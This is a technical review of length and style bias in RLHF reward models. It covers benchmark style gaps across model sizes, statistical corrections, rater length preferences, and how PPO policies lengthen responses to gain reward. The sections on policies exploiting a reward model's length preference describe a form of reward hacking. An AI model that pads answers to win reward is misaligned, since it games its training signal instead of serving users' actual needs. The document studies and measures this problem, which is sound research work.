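In 2024 results, Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward and a leading Skywork model with 8 billion parameters had similar averages over all nine comparisons, at 69.5% and 70.1%. Nemotron did better on Hard pairs, scoring 56.1%, while the Skywork model scored 46.6%, which is worse than guessing. Nemotron also had a smaller style gap, at 24.9 points compared with 42.4 for Skywork.

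The larger model, the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, depended less on style but was not especially good at detecting errors. It scores correctness and verbosity separately, so Liu, Yao and colleagues could check whether it distinguished them. Its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong responses only on the safety questions. In mathematics and programming, the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

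By July 2025, the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 92.8%, and an experimental version trained on more data reached 96.0% overall and 93.5% on Hard pairs. Accuracy on Hard pairs had roughly doubled in less than a year with no increase in model size.

### Two reasons for a smaller style gap

Suppose a reward model gives the correct response a lead of q for its content, which varies from pair to pair, and gives the more elaborate response a bonus of s. The model is right on an Easy pair if q + s is above zero, and right on a Hard pair if q − s is above zero. The style gap is then

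gap = share of pairs in which q lies between −s and s.

The gap therefore shrinks if the bonus falls. It also shrinks if the model gets better at judging content, because fewer pairs are then close enough for style to determine the ranking.

Converting the accuracies to log-odds helps to separate the two. If q follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution with mean m, and the units are chosen so that its scale is 1, then

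Easy = σ(m + s) and Hard = σ(m − s),

so the difference between their log-odds is exactly 2s. An increase in m alone narrows the gap in percentage points but leaves the gap in log-odds unchanged. The calculation measures the bonus only relative to how widely content leads vary, and it treats four very different subjects as one, so it is only a rough guide. It does fit the Skywork results fairly well. For all seven models that share the same 26 million training pairs, it predicts Normal accuracy to within two points from the Easy and Hard scores.

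### Skywork-Reward-V2 from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues at Skywork report a style gap that shrinks rapidly as their reward models grow. Their results, with the log-odds calculation added, are:

| Pretrained model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 | 2.04 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% | 33.3 | 2.19 |
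| Qwen3, 4B | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% | 24.2 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 91.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% | 33.5 | 2.04 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 91.5% | 84.1% | 67.8% | 23.7 | 1.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, extra data | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 | 1.04 |

The four Qwen3 models offer the best comparison in the benchmark tables between models trained with the same recipe. Their style gap fell by 13.7 points from the smallest model to the largest, with most of the drop between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The other two steps were about two points each, which could be chance given the number of prompts. In log-odds, the gap fell by about a quarter. If the 8-billion model kept its skill at judging content but had the smallest model's style bonus, its gap would be about 28 points. So roughly half of the improvement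 came from better judgment of content and half from a smaller relative bonus for style.

The Llama models show how the gap in percentage points can mislead. From 3 to 8 billion parameters, it fell by more than half, from 23.7 points to 10.5, while the log-odds gap stayed at about 1.6. On this calculation, the larger model detected far more errors but gave style the same relative weight. Size may not be the reason it detected more, since the 8-billion model starts from a different Llama release. In the 26-million-pair series, the 8-billion model based on Llama also has half the percentage-point style gap of the one based on Qwen3, yet their log-odds gaps are almost equal.

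More data lowered both measures. The experimental model has the same size and starting point as the other 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but Liu and colleagues added pairs to its training data that their curation had discarded, with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. The log-odds gap fell from 1.62 to 1.04, a larger drop than across the whole Qwen3 range.

The Gemma 2 reward models that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained on about 75,000 pairs showed no such improvement with size. Their style gap stayed near 44 points, and their log-odds gap stayed between 2.1 and 2.3. In the WorldPM study, models trained on just 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs depended much less on style at 72 billion parameters than at 7 billion. That is evidence against the explanation that extra parameters help only when the training set is large enough to teach the difference between style and content. The pretrained models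 or the quality of the labels may matter more than the number of training pairs.

### Mixed results in older families

The full RM-Bench results from 2024 include four more pairs of reward models with related names and different sizes. Tülu 2 DPO, an open chatbot with an implicit reward, comes in several sizes, but only the 13-billion version is among them. The style gaps of the four pairs, in percentage points, are:

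| Reward models | All subjects, smaller | All subjects, larger | Chat, smaller | Chat, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B and 20B | 40.3 | 31.9 | 72.7 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 2.5 preference mix, 13B and 70B | 23.5 | 22.1 | 68.1 | 54.6 |
| Tülu 2.5 UltraFeedback, 13B and 70B | 15.1 | 32.9 | 38.3 | 64.1 |
| SteerLM, 13B and 70B | 39.0 | −6.0 | 45.0 | −27.5 |

Both InternLM2 models come from a series trained on 2.4 million private preference pairs. The overall style gap fell by 8.4 points, but it fell by only four in chat, where detailed responses are almost nine times as long as concise ones. With 183 chat prompts, that four-point drop could be chance. In mathematics, where lengths differ much less, the gap went from 8.5 points to −2.5. The overall style gap can therefore shrink while the preference for much longer chat answers hardly changes. The Skywork table averages over all subjects,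 so the same could be true of the Qwen3 models.

The Tülu models trained on a mixture of preference datasets show the reverse pattern. Their overall gap barely moved, while their chat gap narrowed by 13.5 points. Of the two UltraFeedback models, the smaller was right on only 48.1% of Normal pairs, so it had learned almost nothing useful for this test. Its small gap makes bias appear to increase greatly with size, but doesn't show that the smaller model judged responses well.

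SteerLM's length bias reversed in the larger model, which favoured concise chat answers so strongly that it did better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. Both sizes scored 54.9% on Normal pairs, so the reversal didn't come from better error detection. The two models may also have been trained with different recipes, so the reversal can't be attributed to size unless we know the recipes were the same.

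Scores for the same model can also vary between publications. Liu, Yao and colleagues report that InternLM2-20B scores 82.6% on Easy pairs and 50.7% on Hard ones, a style gap of 31.9 points. Liu and colleagues at Skywork report 79.4% and 62.8%, a gap of 16.6 points. This 15.3-point difference between publications is larger than the difference between the two InternLM2 sizes. Combining a small model's score from one table with a large model's score from another could easily create a false trend.

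### Four datasets at one size

RM-Bench also compares models of the same size. For each of four datasets, the Tülu 2.5 series includes an ordinary reward model and a DPO policy with an implicit reward, both with 13 billion parameters and trained on 60,000 pairs from that dataset.

| Training data | Normal accuracy, reward model | Style gap, reward model | Style gap, implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
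| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 61.4% | 19.5 | −16.0 |
| StackExchange votes | 60.3% | 63.0 | 42.3 |
| Nectar | 55.5% | 16.1 | 61.3 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 54.2% | 71.5 | 53.3 |

The ordinary reward models trained on Anthropic's data and on StackExchange votes performed about equally well when style didn't differ, but their style gaps differed by 43.5 points. The differences between models of different sizes that plausibly share a training recipe are all much smaller. The Chatbot Arena model was right on 87.0% of Easy pairs and 15.5% of Hard ones, so for much of the benchmark its scores mainly reflected which response was more elaborate.

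The training method matters too, though less than the data in these results. On the Nectar data, the gap was 16.1 points for the ordinary reward model and 61.3 for the implicit reward.

### Reasoning reward models and published totals

Some newer reward models write out an assessment before giving a verdict. J1, a reasoning model from Whitehouse and colleagues, scored 73.4% on RM-Bench with 8 billion parameters and 82.7% with 70 billion. In their comparison, Liu and colleagues report only these overall scores, not the Easy and Hard scores needed to calculate how size affects J1's sensitivity to style.

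Reward models with nearly the same total score can have very different style gaps. In the Skywork table, InternLM2-20B averages 72.1% with a style gap of 16.6 points, while Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B averages 72.2% with a gap of 44.4 points. J1's gain of 9.3 points could therefore have come from any mixture of better judgment and weaker style preference. The same comparison lists two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1, another reasoning model, that were built on different pretrained models. Their totals are 79.1% and 83.9%, so the choice of starting model alone can make a difference about half as large as J1's gain.

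### Comparing models from different developers

In the same RM-Bench table, style gaps don't consistently rise or fall with reward model size. Three older models with 8 billion parameters have gaps of 21 to 27 points, four with 27 or 70 billion have gaps of 38 to 47, and Nemotron-340B has a gap of 24.9. Comparing only the first two groups could suggest that larger models are more biased, but that comparison ignores differences in training recipes.

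These models differ in training data, pretrained model and release date, and many are closely related. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Two of the 27-billion-parameter models have almost identical gaps, 46.8 and 46.9, but both start from Gemma 2, so they aren't fully independent evidence about size.

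In controlled training runs by Malik and colleagues, starting from an instruction-tuned model improved scores more than increasing model size did. They trained reward models on a combined dataset of about 350,000 pairs. The best run starting from Llama 3.1 8B before any instruction training averaged 64.9% on RewardBench 2. Starting from the instruction-tuned version of the same model raised this by 7.9 points, to 72.8%. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters then added only 3.3 points. They tried fewer training settings at 70 billion, so the comparison may slightly understate the benefit of size.

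Larger models didn't do better in every area either. The score for staying on topic fell from 90.7% at 8 billion parameters to 86.5% at 70 billion. In a second pair, based on the Tülu 3 chatbots, it fell from 88.9% to 77.8%. But among the Skywork models based on Qwen3, it rose from 79.4% at the smallest size to 96.4% at the largest. The total score can therefore improve with size while one skill gets worse, and whether that skill improves or declines can depend on how the models were trained.

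### Estimating the effect of length in 33 reward models

Huang and colleagues took a different approach, which uses each reward model's scores instead of its accuracy. They assume that a score has two parts:

r(x, y) = true reward + b(length of y),

where b is a smooth curve showing how much the model adds or subtracts for length. To estimate b at a given length, they fit a straight line to the scores of responses with similar lengths. A response whose length differs by d gets the weight

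w = (1 − (d/D)³)³,

where D is the largest difference in length that the fit includes. Close neighbours count most, and the weight falls to zero at the edge. Repeating this at every length produces a curve, because the slope can change from one region to the next. They then refit the curve several times with less weight on unusual scores, and subtract it from the original scores.

Suppose responses of about 1,000 characters average a score of 2.0 and those of about 500 characters average 1.5. A long response that scores 2.2 ranks above a short one that scores 1.9. Subtracting the average score for each response's length leaves the long one with 0.2 and the short one with 0.4, so the short one now ranks higher.

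On RewardBench, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.293 to 0.023 across 33 reward models and raised the average benchmark score by about three points. A simpler penalty of 0.001 per character reduced the correlation only to 0.209, partly because it made some models favour short responses.

The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length, but on RewardBench the shorter response is correct 60% of the time. Huang and colleagues got the highest accuracy there when they multiplied the correction by 1.4, which goes beyond neutralizing length and favors short answers. On a benchmark whose better answers tend to be longer, the same correction could remove credit that the longer answers deserve. The method also works on pooled scores, and in Fein and colleagues' tests it did not reduce the correlation between length and score within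 prompts.

The 33 models varied widely, but the study averages the length effect over all of them and doesn't break it down by size. Huang and colleagues examined ten leading models more closely with two tests. The first used 17 pairs designed to expose length bias. In the second, five chatbots answered the same questions normally, in as much detail as possible, and as concisely as possible, and the researchers measured how much each reward model's win rates changed.

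Eight of the ten models showed a strong length bias. InternLM2-7B was one of them and InternLM2-20B was not, which is consistent with the 20B model's smaller overall style gap on RM-Bench. The other model without a strong bias has only 8 billion parameters, and its developers had added training data designed to counter several biases. Nine of the ten models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these results can't establish a trend with size.

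The same method could provide a better test. RewardBench publishes the individual scores, and correcting 300,000 of them takes about 30 seconds on one processor. A researcher could fit the length curve separately for each model size in a family such as Skywork's, divide each curve by the spread of that model's scores, and compare the slopes.

### Models from the largest AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models appear in these benchmark tables only as judges, which are general chatbots prompted to rate or choose responses. On RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues list GPT-4o at 73.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 74.5%. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues measured 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5% for Claude Opus 4. None of these figures isolates the effect of length, and a chatbot judging responses may behave differently from the reward model used to train it.

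OpenAI ran the tests on edited summaries, and the WorldPM results came mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team. Both studies include length measurements for the companies' own reward models, but not for the ones behind current commercial chatbots.

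## How much of the length preference is error and how much comes from the raters

A reward model can favour longer responses because the raters did, or because it relies on length more than their choices justify. Only the excess is the model's error relative to its training data. The raters may also be wrong to prefer longer responses, but that error comes from the labels. More parameters and data can remove the excess, but they don't train the model to drop a preference that the labels contain.

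### What a perfect fit keeps

Take one pair of responses. Let η be the share of raters who would choose response A, and p the probability that the reward model assigns to that choice. Averaged over many raters, the Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is

loss = H(η) + KL(η ‖ p), where H(η) = −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η).

H(η) reflects disagreement among raters, and no model can reduce it. The KL term measures how far the prediction p is from the raters' actual split η, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

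In the earlier example, where raters choose the longer response 60% of the time and the model can detect only length, the lowest possible loss is 0.673. A model that overrates length and predicts that raters choose the longer response 75% of the time has a loss of 0.727, which is worse than the 0.693 it would get by ignoring length. Relying too much on length therefore raises the loss, so training tends to remove the excess.

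Training can misestimate how much raters value length itself if the model sees too few pairs, or if it lacks the capacity to detect quality and uses length as a substitute. Suppose the longer response is the better one in 65 of 100 pairs. Raters give the better response a bonus of 1.39 in log-odds and the longer one a bonus of 0.20, because they also like length for its own sake. They then choose the longer response in about 62 pairs. A reward model that can't detect quality gives length a bonus of about 0.50, of which 0.20 matches the raters' own taste and 0.30 is excess. A model that detects quality perfectly gives length a bonus of 0.20.

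With enough capacity and data, p approaches η on every pair and the excess disappears. The bonus of 0.20 stays, because a model without it would predict the raters' choices less well.

Most pairs have only one label, so this argument assumes, among other things, that the model infers η from similar pairs. If it memorizes the labels instead, its training loss falls but p gets no closer to η.

Some errors may also arise because a reward model gives each response a single score, which can't represent every pattern of length preference. Human annotators in *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was pronounced. Given answers of 100, 300 and 500 words, such raters could prefer 300 words to 100, 500 to 300, and 100 to 500. No three scores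 can reproduce that cycle, so even a model with unlimited capacity would make errors.

Finally, the training pairs must let the model distinguish length from the features that accompany it. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that many reward functions can explain the same preference data, however large the sample, so a misleading feature may be indistinguishable from a relevant one. If every longer response in the data also contained more facts, a model could fit the labels perfectly by rewarding either length or facts. The difference would show only on new responses that were long but contained few facts.

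### Why correlations by size are hard to read

Researchers who compare reward models of different sizes usually report the correlation between reward and length, which can change even when the excess and the label preference stay the same. The next two calculations do not come from published studies.

Suppose again that length is the only feature a reward model can use and that raters choose the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs. The best predictor gives the longer response a 60% chance every time, so it always ranks the longer response first. Its phi with length is 1, while the labels' phi is 0.20. The model's probabilities are exactly right, so none of the 0.80 difference is estimation error, even though it looks like a severe bias. The difference comes from turning each 60% chance into a definite choice. The model could match the labels' phi by picking the longer response in a random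 60 pairs, but its accuracy would fall from 60% to 52%.

Phi can also fall below the labels' value without any overcorrection. In the earlier comparison, phi was 1.00 for the weak detector of correctness and 0.12 for the strong one, but both gave the longer response an average probability of 60%, the same as the raters' share. The WorldPM models' phi stayed above the voters' but tended to fall with size. This pattern could come from excess dependence on length or from well-calibrated predictions based on incomplete information.

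Averaging the predicted probabilities would avoid this problem. For each model size, a researcher could compute σ(score of the longer response − score of the shorter one) on every test pair and compare the average with the share of pairs in which raters chose the longer response. This check would detect a model that overrates length overall, but not one that uses length as a substitute for quality, since the model with the bonus of 0.50 also predicts the right average.

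The second calculation concerns R². Let

reward = length + c · quality,

where length and quality are independent and each has a variance of 1. The variance of the reward is 1 + c², so length accounts for a share R² = 1/(1 + c²) of it. Now raise c from 0.5 to 2, as if a larger model had become better at detecting quality:

| | c = 0.5 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gained per unit of length | 1 | 1 |
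| R² of length | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Units of quality that one unit of length can offset | 2 | 0.5 |

R² falls by three-quarters, but the length bias is as large as before because the coefficient on length doesn't change. If two responses are equally good and one is a unit longer, the longer one still scores one point higher, which gives it a 73% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula.

As c rises, a unit of length offsets less quality. With c at 0.5, a response that is one unit longer can beat one that is almost two units better. With c at 2, the same extra length makes up for only half a unit of quality. This helps anyone selecting among responses of varied quality. The lower R² that Rafailov and colleagues found in their larger Pythia models could reflect this kind of improvement, a smaller coefficient on length, or both.

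The second term in the formula need not be quality. Random noise or differences between prompts would lower R² just as much. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with reward models trained on WebGPT from the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the Vicuna chatbot. The Spearman correlation between score and length was 0.51 for the 7-billion model and 0.27 for the 13-billion model, which appears to be good evidence that length dependence shrinks with size.

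But accuracy rose only from 62.2% to 63.3%. If the larger model had replaced much of its reliance on length with better judgment, we might expect a bigger gain. Its scores may instead have varied more for reasons unrelated to the raters' choices. Bu and colleagues also don't say whether they computed the correlation within prompts. A reward model built on Llama 3 8B was more accurate than either, at 64.5%, but had a correlation of 0.44. The result is therefore consistent with a falling length bias, but establishing one would require the coefficient on length at fixed quality.

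### When raters choose the longer response

Raters' overall preference for longer responses is usually modest. In the reward model training data for *RRM* (2024), the chosen response was the longer one about 60% of the time, so the 60% in the calculations is realistic. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were only slightly longer on average and that length was weakly related to the probability of being chosen.

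A study of lawyers tested more directly whether raters respond to length itself. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys with a median of ten years' experience picked the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time. But that answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers could have been choosing by length.

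To separate the two, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answers and regenerated the weaker ones with a target length that reversed the gap. If an excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 600, the target for the new weaker answer was 1,400 words. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of the changed pairs. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

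Yang and colleagues estimated the contribution of length by assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

before = 50 + Q + L and after = 50 + Q − L,

where L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else, in percentage points. This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage. With only 12 lawyers the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval for the share runs from about 44% to 94%.

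Even the high end of that range wouldn't prove that the lawyers made a mistake. A longer answer from the same language model may contain more useful analysis, despite instructions to write at a lower level, and Yang and colleagues say their calculation can't separate length bias from substance. Some details do suggest that the lawyers used length as a shortcut. They took a median of less than two minutes per comparison, although the answers could differ by more than 3,000 words. In the original comparisons, they weren't significantly more likely to pick the longer answer when the difference in length was larger. If they valued the extra analysis, their preference should have been stronger when there was more of it, unless the benefit levelled off quickly.

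Medical answers are a clearer case of a misleading preference. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning responses in pairwise comparisons were systematically longer, but preferred responses tended to be rated lower on the qualities most important for clinical safety. Longer answers may have been better in other respects, such as clarity. But a reward model that fitted these preferences perfectly would favour answers that were worse on the qualities most important for safety.

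### Length without new information

In many settings, people want detailed responses. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides response quality into desirability, which doesn't depend on length and includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the response. The researchers estimated information mass with conditional entropy, which measures how much information the response adds to the instruction.

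In a test of the division, GPT-4 compared altered versions of its own answers with the originals. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated version won less than half of the comparisons. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also did worse than the originals when their information mass was about the same. Answers won more often when they covered the topic more thoroughly and less often when they were concise. GPT-4 was therefore not rewarding length alone.

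Human judges ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order. On Alpaca Eval's questions, they chose concise answers over the originals 10.8% of the time and detailed answers 61.6% of the time. On AdapAlpaca, which uses reference answers of similar length, the figures were 29.6% and 56.0%, each about half as far from 50%. The remaining half must come from something besides the difference in length, though this split is approximate because changing the reference answers may have affected more than length.

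Ten reward models also gave detailed answers the highest average score, originals the next and concise answers the lowest. The study presents this as length bias, but the ranking alone is weak evidence because people ranked the answers the same way. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. In log-odds, people's preference for originals over concise answers was about 4.5 times as strong as their preference for detailed answers over originals. In the reward models' average scores, the ratio was 2.4. Compared with people, the models gave relatively more credit for expanding an already full answer. That could be the part of their length preference that doesn't come from the raters, but averaging ten models with different score scales is too crude to settle it.

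The division also does not show how much information a reader wants. In one of the study's examples, where the question is whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 575 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. The longer answer could contain more information and still be less useful to the reader.

### The cost of removing length everywhere

Developers disagree about how to handle a length preference that comes from raters. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), on the training of the ChatGLM chatbots, treats people's preference for longer, well-structured responses as a bias in the data. The developers balanced the response pairs by length, much as Singhal and colleagues did.

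Bu and colleagues argue that this kind of correction discards preferences that people really hold. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants a fuller answer, they say, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct one. They compared an ordinary reward model with two uniform corrections, balanced data and ODIN, a method that discards a separate length score. Their own method also has separate outputs for quality and length, but it adds the length score back with a weight that depends on the prompt:

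reward = quality score + weight(prompt) · length score.

On WebGPT, with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, the results were:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy when raters chose the longer response | Accuracy when raters chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 80.6% | 35.8% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 54.9% | 61.0% |
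| Weighted by prompt | 63.2% | −0.02 | 69.5% | 53.5% |

The uniform corrections gained at least 25 points on pairs where raters chose the shorter response and lost about as many on the rest. Because raters chose the longer response more often, the corrections lost three to four points overall. If all of the ordinary model's dependence on length had been error, removing it should have improved the model's agreement with raters.

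The table can't establish that raters were right to prefer the longer responses. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if the chosen response was longer and "length-neutral" if it was shorter. They didn't ask users how much detail they wanted or classify the prompts independently. Raters who picked long answers out of carelessness would have produced the same pattern of gains and losses.

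The method that weights length by prompt provides better support for their argument. It was more accurate than both uniform corrections in all five settings (WebGPT, two other datasets and two other base models), but it beat the ordinary reward model in only two. Part of its advantage over the uniform corrections may come from correcting less, since it often left a higher correlation with length. The correlation between people's ratings and length also differed among Reddit forums on academia, cooking, baking and law. The method's dependence on length followed those differences more closely than the ordinary model's did, as one would expect if the legitimate amount of length preference varies with the question.

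### Zero correlation as a target

Removing the correlation with length doesn't always reduce accuracy. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the chosen response was longer in 58% of test pairs. They trained an ordinary reward model, then trained a small second network to predict its scores from response length alone. This produced a curve instead of the straight line that many corrections assume. The curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly.

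The two networks then took turns training. While the second one updated the curve, the reward model minimized

loss = |ρ(reward, curve)| + Bradley-Terry loss,

which pushed its scores toward zero correlation with the fitted length effect while it continued to learn from the raters' choices. In a reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B, overall accuracy went from 70.1% to 69.8%. In one built on Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 66.4% to 67.3%. With about 5,000 test pairs, changes this small could be chance, but neither model paid the price that Bu and colleagues found on WebGPT.

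Judging by the accuracies on the two groups of pairs, the Gemma model preferred the longer response in about 69% of pairs before the correction and about 54% afterwards, compared with 58% for the raters. The Qwen model went from about 65% to 57%, almost exactly the raters' rate. So the correction seems to have mostly removed choices of the longer response that the labels didn't support, even though its formal target was zero correlation.

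Zhao and colleagues question that target themselves, writing that it remains open whether human preferences are independent of length. In summarization and open-ended question answering, thorough explanations with supporting evidence usually get higher ratings than brief, vague ones, and some users explicitly ask for a longer answer.

Removing the correlation between a reward model's scores and length can create a bias toward short responses in a model that had no length bias. Suppose a reward model scores quality perfectly and quality has a correlation of 0.3 with length, both measured in standard deviations. The model's scores then also have a correlation of 0.3 with length, even though it has no length bias. To bring that correlation to zero with a linear correction, a developer would have to subtract 0.3 from the score for each standard deviation of length. The longer of two equally good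 responses would then always get the lower score.

In their mathematics test, Fein and colleagues wanted length to make no difference when correctness was fixed, and did not aim for "global length neutrality." The narrower standard is easiest to apply where someone can check the answer. For an open question, a person has to judge whether the added detail was worth reading, and raters who tend to prefer longer answers may judge this badly.

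## Whether a less biased reward model stops responses from growing longer in training

Developers usually notice length bias when a chatbot becomes wordy during training. A less biased reward model should reduce this wordiness, but a lower length correlation on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that it will. The benchmark measures the correlation on a fixed set of responses, while a policy in training keeps writing new ones and moves toward whatever raises its score.

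### How a small preference can nearly double response length

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under the RLHF objective gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model's responses average 100 tokens, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 40. Suppose also that the reward model adds 0.002 points per token, whatever the quality. Of two equally good responses, one that is 100 tokens longer then leads by 0.2 points, which gives it a 55% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. The average length under the best policy is

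starting average + (points per token · variance of length) / β.

With β at 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, responses grow by 0.002 · 1,600 / 0.04 = 80 tokens, from 100 to 180. The preference that causes this growth barely affects a comparison of two responses. Training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, so this calculation does not predict the growth in any real run.

Benchmarks check which response scores higher, not by how much. If every score doubled, benchmark accuracy wouldn't change, but the increase in this example would be 160 tokens. *Reward Bias Substitution* states the general rule that multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. It also cites a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy after PPO.

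The policy may also write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired responses from the whole course of training with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts, and used a stronger "gold" reward model to judge which was better. The ordinary reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs where the responses used only tokens that its training data made possible in that context, and on 58.10% of the other pairs. Responses with tokens outside that range became more common as training went on. Dai and colleagues didn't study length, but a reward model's preference for length could become unreliable in the same way once responses are longer than its training examples.

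### How much of the reward came from length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO against their reward models. To separate out the reward gained from longer responses, they sorted responses from before and after training into 20-token buckets by length. They calculated the change in average reward within each bucket, then averaged these changes across buckets, weighted by the number of responses in each. They called this the non-length reward gain.

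Suppose responses fall into two length buckets. Short responses score 0 on average before training and 0.1 after, and long ones score 1.0 before and 1.1 after. If the share of long responses rises from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9. If lengths had stayed the same, the average reward would have risen by only 0.1, or 14% of that 0.7 gain.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
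| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The WebGPT figure is the most striking but also one of the least reliable, because responses grew so much that few buckets held examples from both before and after training. Stack had the same problem. Singhal and colleagues repeated the training with a KL penalty three times as large, which kept the lengths closer together. The non-length share of the gain rose to only 15.1% on WebGPT. It was 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD.

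Stack's share may be higher because its responses were already close to the maximum length before PPO, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more. Singhal and colleagues also suggest that technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

The calculation can't show that the rest of the gain was undeserved, because it counts the improvement as an effect of length even when a policy's longer answers contain more correct information.

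### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

The reward is highest at the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. AlpacaFarm's 12 language-model "annotators" compared the resulting policies with the starting model by choosing between pairs of responses.

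| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A length reward that ignored content did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preference pairs. This may be partly because the annotators favour long responses, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, responses from the model trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens, only 18 more than the starting model's. The longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens but won less often.

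The KL penalty seems to have helped. When Singhal and colleagues removed it, responses from policies trained on the length reward grew to 167 tokens on WebGPT and 163 on RLCD, and win rates fell to 53% and 51%. They hypothesize that repetitive padding moves a policy far from its starting model, so the penalty leads the policy to lengthen responses with description instead. Training on length can produce better responses, at least by AlpacaFarm's standard, so a reward model's contribution is hard to judge from win rates alone.

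### Reward models with weaker length correlations

The same study offers a more direct test of whether a less biased reward model keeps responses short. Singhal and colleagues changed the training data in three ways, measured how strongly each reward model's scores correlated with length among responses to the same prompt, and ran PPO against most of these models. Lengths are in tokens.

| Reward model's training data | WebGPT correlation | WebGPT length | Stack correlation | Stack length | RLCD correlation | RLCD length |
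|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 230 | 0.55 | 257 | 0.67 | 94 |
| Balanced by length | −0.13 | not reported | −0.09 | 148 | 0.62 | 82 |
| Random pairing added | 0.35 | 139 | 0.37 | 256 | 0.43 | 112 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 0.67 | 141 | 0.31 | 244 | 0.57 | 97 |

On WebGPT, random pairing halved the correlation between reward and length and cut the growth in length from 130 tokens to 39. On RLCD, it also lowered the correlation substantially, but responses became longer than with the original reward model. The WebGPT reward model trained on low-confidence pairs had almost the same correlation as the original, but training with it led to responses that were 89 tokens shorter.

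Correlation predicts length growth poorly here, perhaps partly because it ignores the size of the scores. In the formula for the best policy, growth depends on how many points the reward model adds per token. A reward model trained only on low-confidence pairs may give responses similar scores, so it could add few points per token even if its scores correlate strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues don't report the points added per token, so this explanation is a guess.

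The balanced Stack model gave the best result. Its responses were shorter than the starting model's 203 tokens and beat those of standard PPO 57% of the time. Removing the length preference from the data can therefore both stop responses from growing and improve them, but it doesn't do so reliably. On RLCD, the balanced model's responses won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO.

### Over-optimization and reward model size

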